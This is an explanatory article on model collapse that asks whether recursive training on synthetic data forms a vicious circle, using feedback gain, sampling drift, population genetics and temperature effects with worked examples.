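# Is model collapse a vicious circle? How training on model-generated data degrades models, and what stops it

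## What a vicious circle is and what recursive training does

Model collapse is the degradation of generative AI models over several rounds of training in which each new model learns from data that earlier models produced. A generative model is a program that learns from examples, such as sentences or photographs, and produces new examples of the same kind. Developers gather many of their examples from the web, which holds a growing amount of model-made text and pictures, so some of one model's output can end up in the next model's training data. Researchers call this recursive training. They call the model-made material synthetic data. Data that did not come from a generative model is human data, which researchers also often call "real data".

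Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, gave the best-known description of the process. They reported that indiscriminate training on generated content causes irreversible defects, and that rare kinds of content disappear first. Many accounts present this as a vicious circle, a chain of causes that returns to its starting point and makes the original harm worse each time round. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) describes a feedback loop in which models reinforce the errors and oversimplifications of synthetic data. According to Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, collapse is inevitable when models train on synthetic data alone, and recovery afterwards is nearly impossible. Richard Baraniuk, an engineer at Rice University whose group ran some of the early experiments, named the cure in Rice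 Magazine's *AI’s Mad Loops*: "without enough fresh real data, future generative models are doomed to MADness". (MAD stands for "model autophagy disorder", after mad cow disease.)

The claim is that recursive training degrades models, that the degradation reinforces itself, and that it continues until training includes fresh human data. Some of these can be true without the others.

### Feedback, gain and three tests

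Feedback occurs when the result of a process affects the process itself. In *The Second Cybernetics*, Maruyama (1963) distinguished negative feedback, which shrinks a departure from the starting state, from positive feedback, which enlarges it. A thermostat provides negative feedback when it turns off the heating in a room that has grown too warm. Maruyama classed vicious circles as positive feedback. One of his examples is a small crack in a rock that collects water. The water freezes and widens the crack, which then collects more water before the next frost.

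The gain of a loop is the factor by which each round multiplies a departure. If each winter makes the crack 1.2 times as wide, the gain is 1.2, and the crack is about six times as wide after ten winters. With a gain of 0.8, a departure shrinks to about a tenth of its size in ten rounds. With a gain of one, it stays the same size.

Real loops also pick up a new disturbance in every round, which makes the gain harder to judge from a graph. A simple model is $x_{t+1} = g\,x_t + e_t$, where $x_t$ is the departure after round $t$, $g$ is the gain and $e_t$ is a new random error of constant typical size. When $g$ is above one, old errors grow and soon become much larger than the new ones. When $g$ is below one, the departure rises at first and then levels off. When $g$ equals one, old errors neither grow nor fade, and the departure drifts further from zero because new errors keep adding to it.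 All three cases can look alike in the first few rounds, so a rising error curve is weak evidence of a vicious circle.

Three tests follow from the definition:

1. **Return.** The effect comes back to its own cause: the degraded output of one model enters the training of the next.
2. **Gain.** Each round enlarges the departure it inherits, so that an earlier loss makes the next loss bigger.
3. **Exit.** Only something from outside the loop ends the process.

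A process can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a scribe drops a page from a manuscript and later scribes copy only the latest copy. The loss passes the exit test because the page is gone for good unless somebody finds an older manuscript. But the missing page does not make the next scribe more likely to drop another, so nothing is amplified. A crack with a gain above one can fail the exit test, because it may split the rock and let the water drain away, which ends the process without outside help.

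An archive of the original human data counts as outside the loop for the exit test, because the loop did not produce it, but using it does not require anyone to write anything new. If an archive is enough to stop the degradation, the popular claim is wrong that *fresh* data is needed, even if it is right that the loop cannot repair itself.

### What passes from one model to the next

A trained generative model assigns a probability to every possible output, high for common kinds and low for rare ones. In Xie and Hu's notation, the training examples come from an unknown distribution $p_{data}$, and training adjusts the model to bring its distribution $p_\theta$ close to $p_{data}$. A language model works one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability that depends on the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product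 of its tokens' probabilities.

The program writes by sampling, which means drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. In *The Collapse of GPT*, published in Communications of the ACM, the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo treats model collapse as basically a statistical problem of finite sampling. Any batch of generated text is finite and covers only part of what went into the model, and the next model learns from that part.

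A setting called temperature changes the probabilities the program uses to draw each word. Suppose three possible next words have probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the program uses these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 88, 11 and 0.5 per cent, and at 2 they become about 54, 32 and 14 per cent. A low temperature therefore makes rare outputs, the tails of the distribution, even rarer before the next model starts training.

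Developers usually judge a model by its test loss, an average penalty over human data that they kept out of training. For a language model, the penalty is large where the model gave the actual text a low probability. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower values of both measures are better on human text. Shumailov and colleagues also use their first model to score text that later models wrote. A low value there shows only that the first model found that kind of text likely, which can be a symptom of narrowing.

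A model can get much worse on rare texts, the tails of the distribution, with little change in its average test loss. If rare texts make up 1 per cent of the test data and start with the same loss as the other texts, doubling their loss raises the average by only 1 per cent.

A generation is one round of training a model and generating data from it. Shumailov and colleagues describe the data for the next round as a mixture of output from the newest model, data from the previous round and original human data. Their theory covers replacement, in which each model trains only on its predecessor's output and developers discard all older data. Under accumulation, developers add each new synthetic batch to the original human data and all earlier batches. If each batch is as large as the original human data, human data make up half the total after one addition and a tenth after nine. The human share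 keeps falling towards zero, although the amount of human data stays the same. Both arrangements are closed loops if no outside data enter after the first generation.

Shumailov and colleagues identify three sources of error in each generation: the finite sample, which is the main one, a model too simple to represent the data, and a training procedure that misses the best fit. In their example of an overly simple model, the human data form two humps, but the model can represent only a single bell curve. Even with unlimited data and perfect training, the two humps merge in the first generation. Later generations fit a bell curve to a bell curve, so the damage persists without growing, which is a gain of one.

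They write that when the sources combine, individual inaccuracies more often than not add up to a growing overall error. That may well be true, but a sum can grow even if every addition to it is the same size. Xie and Hu's explanation of why collapse compounds has the same gap. They observe that each round starts from a slightly thinner tail than the round before, but that would also happen if the loss merely persisted. For the loss to amplify, the thinner tail must also cause the next round to take more from it.

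### One experiment, several verdicts

Whether a departure grows depends on the measure, and researchers have used "model collapse" for quite different measurements. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which the model begins to lose the tails of the distribution, from late collapse, in which it settles on a distribution that barely resembles the original and often has much less variance. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the term had been used for at least four phenomena, including two that are nearly opposites, collapse onto one or a few outputs and collapse into uniformity.

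Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) give the fullest catalogue of definitions of model collapse in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*. They annotated 28 publications by hand and found eight definitions. Some concern test loss, others concern the shape of the distribution, and one concerns the value of additional data.

They then applied all eight to a single case, linear regression. One begins with inputs and noisy outputs, estimates the relation between them, uses the estimate plus new noise to generate fresh outputs for the same inputs, and estimates again. Their verdicts are these:

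| What counts as collapse | Under replacement | Under accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophic rise in test loss | Yes | No |
| Any rise in test loss compared with human data alone | Yes | Yes |
| Test loss that grows without limit | Yes | No |
| Variance that shrinks towards zero | No | No |
| A changed scaling law (how fast more data lower the loss) | Yes | Yes |
| Loss or blurring of modes, the main clusters in the data | No | No |
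| Loss of the tails | No | No |
| Outputs with no basis in the human data | No | No |

Under accumulation, the latest model's expected test error rises every round towards a limit of $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) times the first model's. Whether this counts as collapse depends on whether the term means any rise in error or only unlimited growth.

The replacement column matters more for whether model collapse is a vicious circle. Each new estimate equals the previous one plus an independent error of the same typical size, so after $n$ rounds the expected squared error is $n$ times what it was after the first. It grows without limit, even though no error makes a later error larger. This meets the third definition in the table, with a gain of exactly one.

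A similar confusion has led researchers to disagree about an actual experiment. Baraniuk's group trained an image generator on faces while synthetic pictures accumulated in the training set. The score measuring how far its images were from real photographs doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the group called this collapse because quality had fallen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same results as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because quality had stopped falling.

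Shumailov and colleagues proved that two kinds of failure occur when one repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from the previous bell curve: the variance shrinks to zero, and the expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the centre of the curve drifts at random, not because the variance shrinks. The expected distance is an average over many imagined repetitions, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) objects that developers only ever see one sequence of models. It instead defines collapse as the model's parameters almost certainly ending up, in the long run, at least some fixed distance from the truth. This is a ninth definition, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) still found no general definition in the field.

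### What the alarming predictions assume

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the early warnings were unrealistic, because most came from studies that replaced earlier training data with synthetic data, whereas developers don't delete existing web data after training a model. They think that when large models are trained on web data, computing power and the quantity and quality of data increase over time, synthetic data accumulate beside human data, and the human share declines. As an example of the growth in quantity, Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third generation on 15 trillion.

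Schaeffer and colleagues also ask how long collapse would take. In the simplest model of repeated sampling, the expected number of generations before only one output remains rises in proportion to the number of examples in each generation. They estimate that, at the scale of the web, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. This is a good reply to predictions of total collapse, but it does little to address worries about the tails, which thin out long before only one output remains.

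They expect some tails and modes to disappear, though they cannot say how many or how fast, and they think scaling laws may change. They expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in test loss.

The argument against catastrophe seems sound as far as it goes, and later work is consistent with it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that, in a network of models that learn from one another, a model trained entirely on synthetic data need not collapse if the model supplying its data learns only from stable sources. So the collapse that Xie and Hu call "inevitable" is inevitable for a chain of models trained on its own output, but not for every model without human data of its own. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) reports from earlier studies that stability depends on how good the first model is, how much human data developers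 retain and how the training set grows.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the guarantees for accumulation cover only average test loss. When they wrote, they knew of no work linking the way data accumulate to other kinds of collapse, including the loss of tails. They also grant that their conditions might change, or might not suit settings other than initial training on web data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Koyejo are not neutral, because they helped write the research on accumulation that their assessment favours.

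### Narrowing without a loop

Chatbots can give monotonous answers for reasons unrelated to recursive training. After first training a model on a large body of text, developers put it through post-training, in which they fine-tune it on example answers, train it towards answers that judges prefer, and often reward it for correct solutions (reinforcement learning).

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how diversity changed across the training stages of Olmo 3, a family of models whose makers release a copy from every stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, across 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The version that reasons at length before answering lost 62 per cent of the original model's diversity in fine-tuning. It lost another 4 points in preference training and regained 4 in reinforcement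 learning. The version that answers directly lost 38, 23 and 5 points in the same three stages. Versions that went straight to reinforcement learning kept an average of 93 per cent of the original model's diversity.

In Olmo 3, fine-tuning caused more of this narrowing than preference training, which often gets the blame. The example answers used to fine-tune the reasoning version came from just two other models. Part of the lost variety was only wrong answers disappearing. On one programming test, 38 per cent of the drop remained when Karouzos and colleagues compared correct answers alone. The direct-answer version started from the narrowed reasoning model, and fine-tuning it on a broader mix of sources restored a median of 40 per cent of the lost diversity. That mix included text from several GPT models, so the recovery did not depend on human writing alone.

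Reward training can also narrow the range of a model's answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this effect to the objective itself, maximising average reward, which can push a model towards a few answers even when many would be equally good. The model learns from its own scored attempts during such a run, but no second generation of the model is trained on its output.

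This narrowing passes the return test only when somebody trains a new model on the narrowed answers. Developers already do this when they fine-tune one model on another's output. The new model then learns from a distribution that post-training had narrowed before sampling removed anything. An experimenter who compares only the first and last generations cannot tell how much of the loss came from post-training and how much from sampling.

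## How rare outputs disappear by chance

Finite sampling can shrink the range of a model's outputs even if the model learns perfectly and nothing favours common outputs over rare ones. In the simplest closed loop, which isolates this effect, a model draws $M$ samples at a temperature of 1. The next model copies the shares in that batch exactly, so an output that makes up 3 of 100 samples gets a probability of 3 per cent. Developers then discard the batch, and the new model draws $M$ samples of its own.

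Shumailov and colleagues used this loop to show the effect of sampling error alone, assuming pure replacement. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) later fixed a misprint in their statement of that assumption.

### One hundred samples per round

Suppose an output has a probability of 1 per cent and $M$ is 100. Each draw misses it with probability 0.99, so all 100 draws miss it with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the next model gives the output a probability of zero, and so does every later model, because each one learns only from the model before.

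The loop can therefore lose outputs but never gain them. As long as two or more remain, the next batch might by luck consist of a single output repeated $M$ times. If there were $K$ outputs at the start, the most common one always has a share of at least $1/K$, so the chance of such a batch is at least $(1/K)^M$ in every round. This bound is very small for a large batch, but it is the same in every round, so over unlimited rounds such a batch occurs with probability one. Every batch after that is identical. Mathematicians call this an absorbing state, meaning one that a process cannot leave.

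Which output survives is random, but Shumailov and colleagues show that each output's probability of being the last one left equals its original share. The output that started at 1 per cent therefore has a 1 per cent chance of taking over completely and a 99 per cent chance of eventually vanishing.

Losses come quickly at first and then slow down. If 100 outputs each have a probability of 1 per cent, on average about 63 of them remain after one round, 47 after two, 38 after three and 16 after ten.

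### Diversity and the tails

A common measure of diversity is $H = 1 - \sum p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the share of output $i$. It is the probability that two independent draws give different outputs. Its expected decline follows from a short argument. Draw twice from the new model, which amounts to picking two items from the last batch, with repetition allowed. With probability $1/M$ both picks land on the same item, and the outputs match. Otherwise they land on two separate items, which the old model drew independently and which therefore differ with probability $H$. Expected diversity thus shrinks by the factor $1 - 1/M$ in every round:

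$$E[H_t] = H_0\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^t$$

With $M = 100$, expected diversity halves in about 69 generations, much more slowly than rare outputs disappear. In the example of 100 equally likely outputs, about 84 have vanished after ten generations, while expected diversity has fallen by only about a tenth.

The gap is much wider for large batches. With a million samples per round, $H$ takes about 693,000 generations to halve, yet an output with a probability of one in ten million has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in the first batch. A million such outputs would together make up a tenth of everything the model produces, and about 905,000 of them would vanish in the first round. Most of the other 95,000 would appear once, so the next model would give each of those a probability of one in a million, ten times its earlier probability. The group would keep roughly its tenth of the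 total, and $H$ would hardly change, because it depends on the squares of the probabilities, which are negligible for outputs this rare.

A collection of a million human texts would miss just as many of these outputs. But a second collection could still contain the missing ones, which the new model cannot produce.

How long an output lasts depends mainly on how often it occurred at the start. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proved that an output that occurs $c$ times in the original data survives $k$ rounds with probability at least $1 - e^{-c/k}$. A word that occurred 1,000 times is almost certain to survive 100 rounds and has at least a 63 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. The paper concludes that a model may need very many rounds to forget relatively frequent words.

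*First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* (Benati, Londei and colleagues, 2025) estimates when the first output disappears. In its approximation, an output with $c$ expected occurrences per batch has vanished by round $t$ with probability $e^{-2c/t}$. By this formula, the word with 1,000 occurrences has an even chance of disappearing within about 2,900 rounds. The average wait for the first loss among all outputs grows in proportion to the batch size. For 100 outputs of unequal probability and batches of a million samples, the formula predicted a first loss after 46.4 rounds on average, and simulations gave 45.6.

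Benati and colleagues then tested the formula on a small neural network that learned to predict sequences with 30 possible states and was then retrained on its own predictions, with 100,000 samples per round. In 100 repetitions, the first state vanished after about 311 rounds on average, and the spread of waiting times closely matched the formula's prediction. They take this to mean that the formula holds regardless of the model used.

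One small network is weak evidence for such a general claim, and other networks behave differently. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compared several networks with the exact sampling process. Two sequence models gave some probability to items they had never seen, and their range of outputs narrowed more slowly than it would from sampling alone. An image model concentrated on its most common outputs, and its range narrowed faster.

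Smoothing of this kind also means that the loss of a rare output need not be permanent. If a network never gives any output a probability of exactly zero, an output missing from one batch can appear in a later one. But the network may produce it at the wrong rate, and may also produce outputs that never occurred in the human data.

### A fair game that still ends

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) examines a more general property behind these calculations. It concerns exponential families, a large class of statistical models that includes the bell curve and a plain table of probabilities. Fitting such a model uses only certain averages of the data, such as the share of each output. If each new model is the maximum-likelihood fit to its predecessor's samples (the fit that makes those samples most probable), the expected value of each average in the next round equals its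 current value.

A sequence with this property is a martingale. The textbook example is a gambler's money in a fair game. On average the gambler neither wins nor loses, but one who keeps playing against an opponent with limited funds will eventually have all the money or none of it.

The same reasoning applies to an output's share. Once the share is zero, its next value must average zero and cannot be negative, so it stays at zero. A share of 100 per cent stays fixed for the same reason. Sampling keeps changing any share in between, so an output that fills $k$ of the $M$ places in a batch will eventually fill either all $M$ or none. Its expected final count must still be $k$, so the chance that it fills all $M$ is $k/M$.

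Jangjoo and colleagues write that the process ends in states that "amplify initial biases" in the data. This is a fair description of a single run, in which a 60 to 40 split becomes 100 to 0 or 0 to 100. But only the initially rarer output survives in 40 per cent of runs, so the loop does not reliably exaggerate the original imbalance, and the average over many runs is still 60 to 40.

The loop can also end with more than one possible output. In one of their models, each sample is a row of on/off switches, and the fit depends only on how many are on. The loop can stop when every sample has the same number of switches on, with all arrangements of that number still equally likely. How much variety disappears therefore depends on which features the model represents. In some of their models, adding even one outside data point per round prevents the collapse.

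### Why a bell curve narrows while its average width stays the same

In Shumailov and colleagues' repeated bell-curve fits, the variance goes to zero even though the expected variance never changes. The expected variance stays constant because they use an unbiased estimate of the variance, one that is correct on average.

Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, so the average variance across runs stays the same, but the variance in a typical run shrinks. In a simplified version, the variance starts at one and the factor is either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. Their average is one, but three of the four are below one. After ten rounds, a run with five rises and five falls has a variance of only 0.24. A few runs have much larger variances, up to about 58, which keep the average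 at one.

With realistic batches the factor is much closer to one, so the typical variance shrinks more slowly, by roughly $1/M$ of its value per round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* reports a simulation with 100 samples per round, a true variance of 1 and 10,000 repetitions, in which the centre of the curve was known and only the variance was estimated. After 100 rounds, about 10 per cent of the runs had a variance below 0.05. After 500 rounds, more than 70 per cent did, while the largest variance exceeded 10,000. The average squared error was above 12,000, but more than 10,000 of that came from the single run with the largest variance, so the average does not reflect how narrow most of the curves had become.

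The centre of the curve wanders as well if the model has to estimate it. *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)* (2024) restates the formula for the overall variance of samples across many repetitions. After $t$ rounds, and leaving out small corrections, it is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{t}{M}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the original variance. The 1 stands for the average width of the curves, which stays constant. The $t/M$ stands for the scatter of their centres, which increases by the same amount each round.

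In a typical single run, however, the centre eventually settles at a constant value, as Suresh and colleagues show. Its steps are proportional to the curve's current width, so they shrink as the curve narrows, usually leaving a thin spike slightly away from the original centre. The same paper shows that the time the curve takes to narrow to any given width grows roughly in proportion to $M$.

### The same process in genetics

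Biologists worked out most of this about a century ago. The Wright–Fisher model, named after the geneticists Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher, describes a population with a fixed number of gene copies. Each new generation consists of that many copies drawn at random from the previous one, with repetition allowed. Iglesias-Ramas, Lipani and Allen (2024) stress in *Population genetics* that the model is neutral, because every copy has the same chance of being passed on, whichever variant it is. The resulting random change in the variants' shares is called genetic drift.

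Gilestro shows that the sampling loop with a perfect learner is exactly this process:

| Population genetics | Recursive training |
|---|---|
| One copy of a gene | One sample in a training batch |
| Allele (a variant of the gene) | A distinct output |
| Number of gene copies | $M$, the number of samples per round |
| Heterozygosity | Diversity, $H$ |
| Fixation (one allele takes over) | Only one output remains |

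The population in this comparison is the batch of training samples, not a group of models, even though each round corresponds to a generation of models.

Because of this equivalence, geneticists' results apply here too. A population of a million people has two million copies of most genes, and Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues calculate that drift needs 1.38 million generations, or about 28 million years, to halve its diversity. Formulas by the geneticists Motoo Kimura and Tomoko Ohta give the average time that a variant takes to vanish or take over. For the output with a 1 per cent share and 100 samples per round, the average is about nine rounds if it vanishes and about 200 if it takes over.

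The perfect learner lacks mutation, which in nature supplies new variants and can balance the losses from drift. Gilestro added a mutation rate to the copying step and could then reproduce the behaviour of the networks that smooth.

Several researchers have independently noticed the link with genetics. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, described it as "largely overlooked", while Gilestro lists four earlier versions. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves it for a stock of public text in which synthetic words replace only a fraction $\alpha$ each round. The expected share of any group of words stays the same, and the variance of each round's change is proportional to $\alpha^2$. For a synthetic batch of a given size, replacing a tenth of the stock each round therefore produces a hundredth of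 the variance of replacing all of it.

*Structural Drift* (Crutchfield and Whalen, 2018) presents a theory first circulated in 2010, before today's language models. It describes a chain of learners. Each infers a model from its teacher's samples, then passes samples from that model to its own student. The paper compares this to the game of Telephone, in which players whisper a phrase from one to the next. If the model is a biased coin, the chain reduces to ordinary genetic drift and ends with all heads or all tails.

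Crutchfield and Whalen added memory by having learners infer small machines whose next symbol can depend on earlier ones. If a machine strictly alternates between 0 and 1, the next learner recovers it exactly from any sufficiently long sample, so both symbols survive forever at equal shares. Drift occurs only where the output is random. By the same logic, a rule that a model always follows can pass intact from one model to the next, while a choice among several good phrasings can drift in every round.

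### How fast the batches must grow

Larger batches slow drift down, and batches that grow fast enough can keep the total error bounded for ever without any outside data. The bell curve with a known width and an unknown centre shows how. A batch of $n_t$ samples adds an expected squared error of $1/n_t$ (in units of the variance), and the errors from successive rounds add up:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2} + \dots$$

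With constant batches of size $n$, the sum after $T$ rounds is $T/n$, which grows without limit. If each batch is twice as large as the last, the sum never exceeds $2/n_0$, double the error of the first model. Linear growth is not quite enough, because the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ also grows without limit, though so slowly that the error after a million rounds would be only about 15 times that of the first model. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* therefore states that batch sizes must grow faster than linearly, in proportion to $t^{1+s}$ for some $s$ above zero.

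That rule assumes that the estimates are right on average. Random errors partly cancel because they move the centre back and forth. If the estimation method also shifts the centre slightly in the same direction every round, the shifts add up. In the paper's example, each shift is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_t}$, so the batches must grow faster than $t^2$.

Growing batches also protect diversity in the discrete loop, because a round with $n_t$ samples multiplies expected diversity by $1 - 1/n_t$. Starting from 100 samples and doubling every round would preserve about 98 per cent of it indefinitely. This takes increasing amounts of computation, since the tenth doubling already requires about 1,000 times as many samples as the first batch. Larger batches reduce later losses but cannot restore outputs that the first batch missed.

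### Drift under the three tests

The loop passes the return test, since each model's output is the next model's entire training set. If the learner is perfect, the loop also passes the exit test, because only an outside source can restore an output that has disappeared.

The chance loss of rare outputs does not pass the gain test. If an output's share falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, its expected share is 1 per cent in every later round. On average the fall neither grows nor shrinks, so the gain is exactly one. Riis concludes that no systematic force drives any word towards extinction. The equation from which Benati and colleagues derive their law contains no such force either, although they call model collapse a "vicious cycle".

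The rarer an output becomes, the more likely it is to vanish in the next round. With 100 samples per round, the chance is 13 per cent for an output with a 2 per cent share and 37 per cent for one with a 1 per cent share. This does not make the process a vicious circle, because the risk is higher only because the output is closer to zero, and its share still has no average tendency to fall. Similarly, someone wandering at random near a cliff is in more danger the closer they are to the edge, even if their steps do not tend towards it.

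The reply also leaves out the outputs that became more common and are now less likely to disappear. Shares must add up to 100 per cent, so when some outputs lose share, others gain it. In the example of 100 equally likely outputs, about 37 per cent vanish in the first round, 26 per cent of those remaining in the second and 20 per cent of those remaining in the third. The rate falls each round, whereas it would rise if each loss made the next one larger.

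Diversity is expected to fall every round, even though no output's share is expected to rise or fall. If two outputs start at 50 per cent each, for example, any change in either direction makes the split less even. Each round removes the same expected fraction of the remaining diversity, $1/M$, so the expected loss shrinks over time, and earlier losses do not speed up later ones. The typical bell curve likewise loses a constant percentage of its variance per round, however narrow it already is.

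All this assumes neutral sampling, and real text generators may not be neutral even without a low temperature. Riis ran the loop for ten rounds on the fiction of Arthur Conan Doyle, using a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it and generating 120,000 tokens per round. As rare word sequences vanished, the model more often had to predict from a shorter stretch of text, which made the prose more generic. Riis argues that common forms thereby gain a "compounding" advantage. He offers the experiment as an illustration rather than a test, but the mechanism he describes systematically favours common phrases, which drift alone does not.

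## When narrowing amplifies itself

With chance alone, the loop has a gain of one, because each output's share stays the same on average. The gain rises above one when some step, such as sampling at a low temperature, favours outputs that are already common, so a small lead grows.

### How temperature multiplies a lead

Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, analysed models that learn from their own output at different temperatures. Temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaling is the same for every output, so the ratio between two probabilities changes like this:

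$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} \;\rightarrow\; \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{1/T}$$

The logarithm of this ratio, the log-odds, is zero when two outputs are equally likely and grows as one becomes more likely than the other. Raising a ratio to a power multiplies its logarithm, so sampling at temperature $T$ multiplies the log-odds by $1/T$. Under replacement, a perfect learner copies the new ratio and the next round multiplies the log-odds by $1/T$ again, so the loop has a gain of $1/T$. Truong and Truong (2025) state this multiplication rule explicitly in *Entropy Collapse*.

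At a temperature of 0.5 the gain is 2, and every round squares the odds. Suppose a model starts with two outputs at 60 and 40 per cent. The odds of 1.5 to 1 become 2.25 to 1, then about 5, 26 and 657 to 1, and the shares become 69/31, 84/16, 96/4 and 99.8/0.2. Each round moves the log-odds twice as far as the round before. The last step is small in percentage points only because the leading output already has 96 per cent.

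Rare outputs decline faster. At a temperature of 0.5, a word that starts at 5 per cent, alongside words at 70 and 25 per cent, becomes about 11 times rarer in the first round and about 176 times rarer again in the second. It is then at about 0.003 per cent, so an ordinary batch of samples may not include it.

A temperature below 1 also amplifies chance imbalances. An exact 50/50 split stays the same, but a batch of 100 samples can easily come out at 55/45. The next round at a temperature of 0.5 turns that into about 60/40, and the split then follows the sequence above. Temperatures closer to 1 have the same effect more slowly. At 0.9, a 60/40 split takes about 23 rounds to reach 99/1.

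A language model applies temperature to one token at a time, so the rule holds for the choice of each next token given the text before it, but only loosely for whole texts.

### Stopping the loop and repairing the damage

Model collapse is a vicious circle when model output sampled at a low temperature replaces the previous training data. Each model trains on the narrowed output of the one before, each loss of diversity makes the next one larger, and nothing inside the loop reverses the trend.

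A developer can stop the amplification without any human data by setting the temperature back to 1. This returns the gain to one, and from then on only chance changes the shares. One round at a temperature of 2 exactly reverses one round at 0.5, provided that no output has vanished in between.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves that changing the temperature only redistributes probability among outputs the model can still produce. It also warns that a higher temperature can return a diversity score to its proper value while the proportions of outputs stay wrong. Changing the temperature can therefore stop the vicious circle, but it can't restore outputs the model can no longer produce.

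### High temperature and growing datasets

At temperatures above 1, the log-odds shrink each round and all surviving outputs become equally likely. Text turns into noise, because meaningless strings of words vastly outnumber sensible ones. Recursive training can therefore ruin a model by making its output either too varied or too narrow.

The high-temperature loop is not a vicious circle in the strict sense, because each round removes less than the one before. At a temperature of 2, the first round removes half of the original log-odds, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. These losses still add up, and in the end the model retains no information about which surviving outputs were common.

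Marchi and colleagues' own model uses accumulation, with one new sample at a time. If the dataset holds $k$ examples, a new sample moves an output's share, on average, by

$$\frac{1}{k+1}\,(\text{share after temperature} - \text{current share})$$

The temperature determines the sign of the bracket, and so the direction of each step, while the size of the dataset affects only the step's length. The steps get shorter, but the sum of $1/k$ grows without bound, so the shares still reach their limit. The table compares the two arrangements, assuming each synthetic batch is as large as the original human data and ignoring sampling error.

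| Synthetic batches so far | Replacement, $T = 0.5$ | Accumulation, $T = 0.5$ | Replacement, $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60/40 | 60/40 | 60/40 |
| 1 | 69/31 | 65/35 | 55/45 |
| 2 | 84/16 | 69/31 | 53/47 |
| 3 | 96/4 | 72/28 | 51/49 |
| 4 | 99.8/0.2 | 75/25 | 51/49 |

When data accumulate, the more common output passes 90 per cent only after 17 synthetic batches. By then it makes up nearly all new samples, and the less common output loses share mostly because new data dilute it. The original human examples of the less common output are still in the dataset, so a developer who can identify them can go back to them.

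At a temperature of exactly 1, accumulation keeps the total drift finite if training errors also average to zero. Marchi and colleagues compare this case to a marginally stable machine, which any small persistent push can send off course. They think this case is especially unlikely on the public web, where every model that contributes text would have to sample without bias. Adding enough outside data in each round can prevent the degeneration, but a small amount does not.

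### Image generators and the trade of variety for quality

Image generators have their own versions of a low temperature. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced the face generator StyleGAN, describes truncation. The program moves each random input part of the way towards the average input, which corresponds to a sort of average face. The pictures look better on average and vary less. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, produce blurry pictures if one just lowers the temperature. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) describes a different method, guidance, which improves the pictures and reduces their variety similarly to truncation.

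*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) puts these settings on one scale, a sampling bias $\lambda$ that equals 1 for ordinary sampling and falls towards 0 as the program stays closer to its most typical outputs. For a bell curve, sampling with bias $\lambda$ multiplies the variance by $\lambda$, which is the same as using a temperature of $\lambda$.

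Whether the narrowing amplifies itself depends on what one measures. At $\lambda = 0.7$ the variance falls by a constant 30 per cent in every round. In the tails, however, the loss accelerates, because the thinner a tail is, the larger the share of it the next round removes. An output two standard deviations from the original centre is at first 14 per cent as likely as one at the centre. After one, two and three rounds it is about 6, 1.7 and 0.3 per cent as likely, which are successive falls of 58, 71 and 83 per cent.

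Alemohammad and colleagues trained a StyleGAN model on faces and a diffusion model on handwritten digits for five generations under replacement. Sampling bias improved the quality of single images but made diversity fall faster. The overall distance from the real images increased with or without the bias. In a ten-generation run, ordinary sampling produced illegible digits. Biased sampling with $\lambda = 0.8$ kept the digits legible, but only roughly one version of each remained. For the digits, keeping the original images in the training data weakened this pattern but did not remove it.

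The bell curve example suggests that quality can survive because when a curve narrows quickly, its center also stops drifting quickly. Someone who inspects pictures one at a time may then see nothing wrong.

Alemohammad and colleagues also report that without sampling bias, a cross-hatched pattern on the faces grew stronger from one generation to the next. They call this amplification, and it might be, but the pattern would also build up if the network added the same amount of it in each generation.

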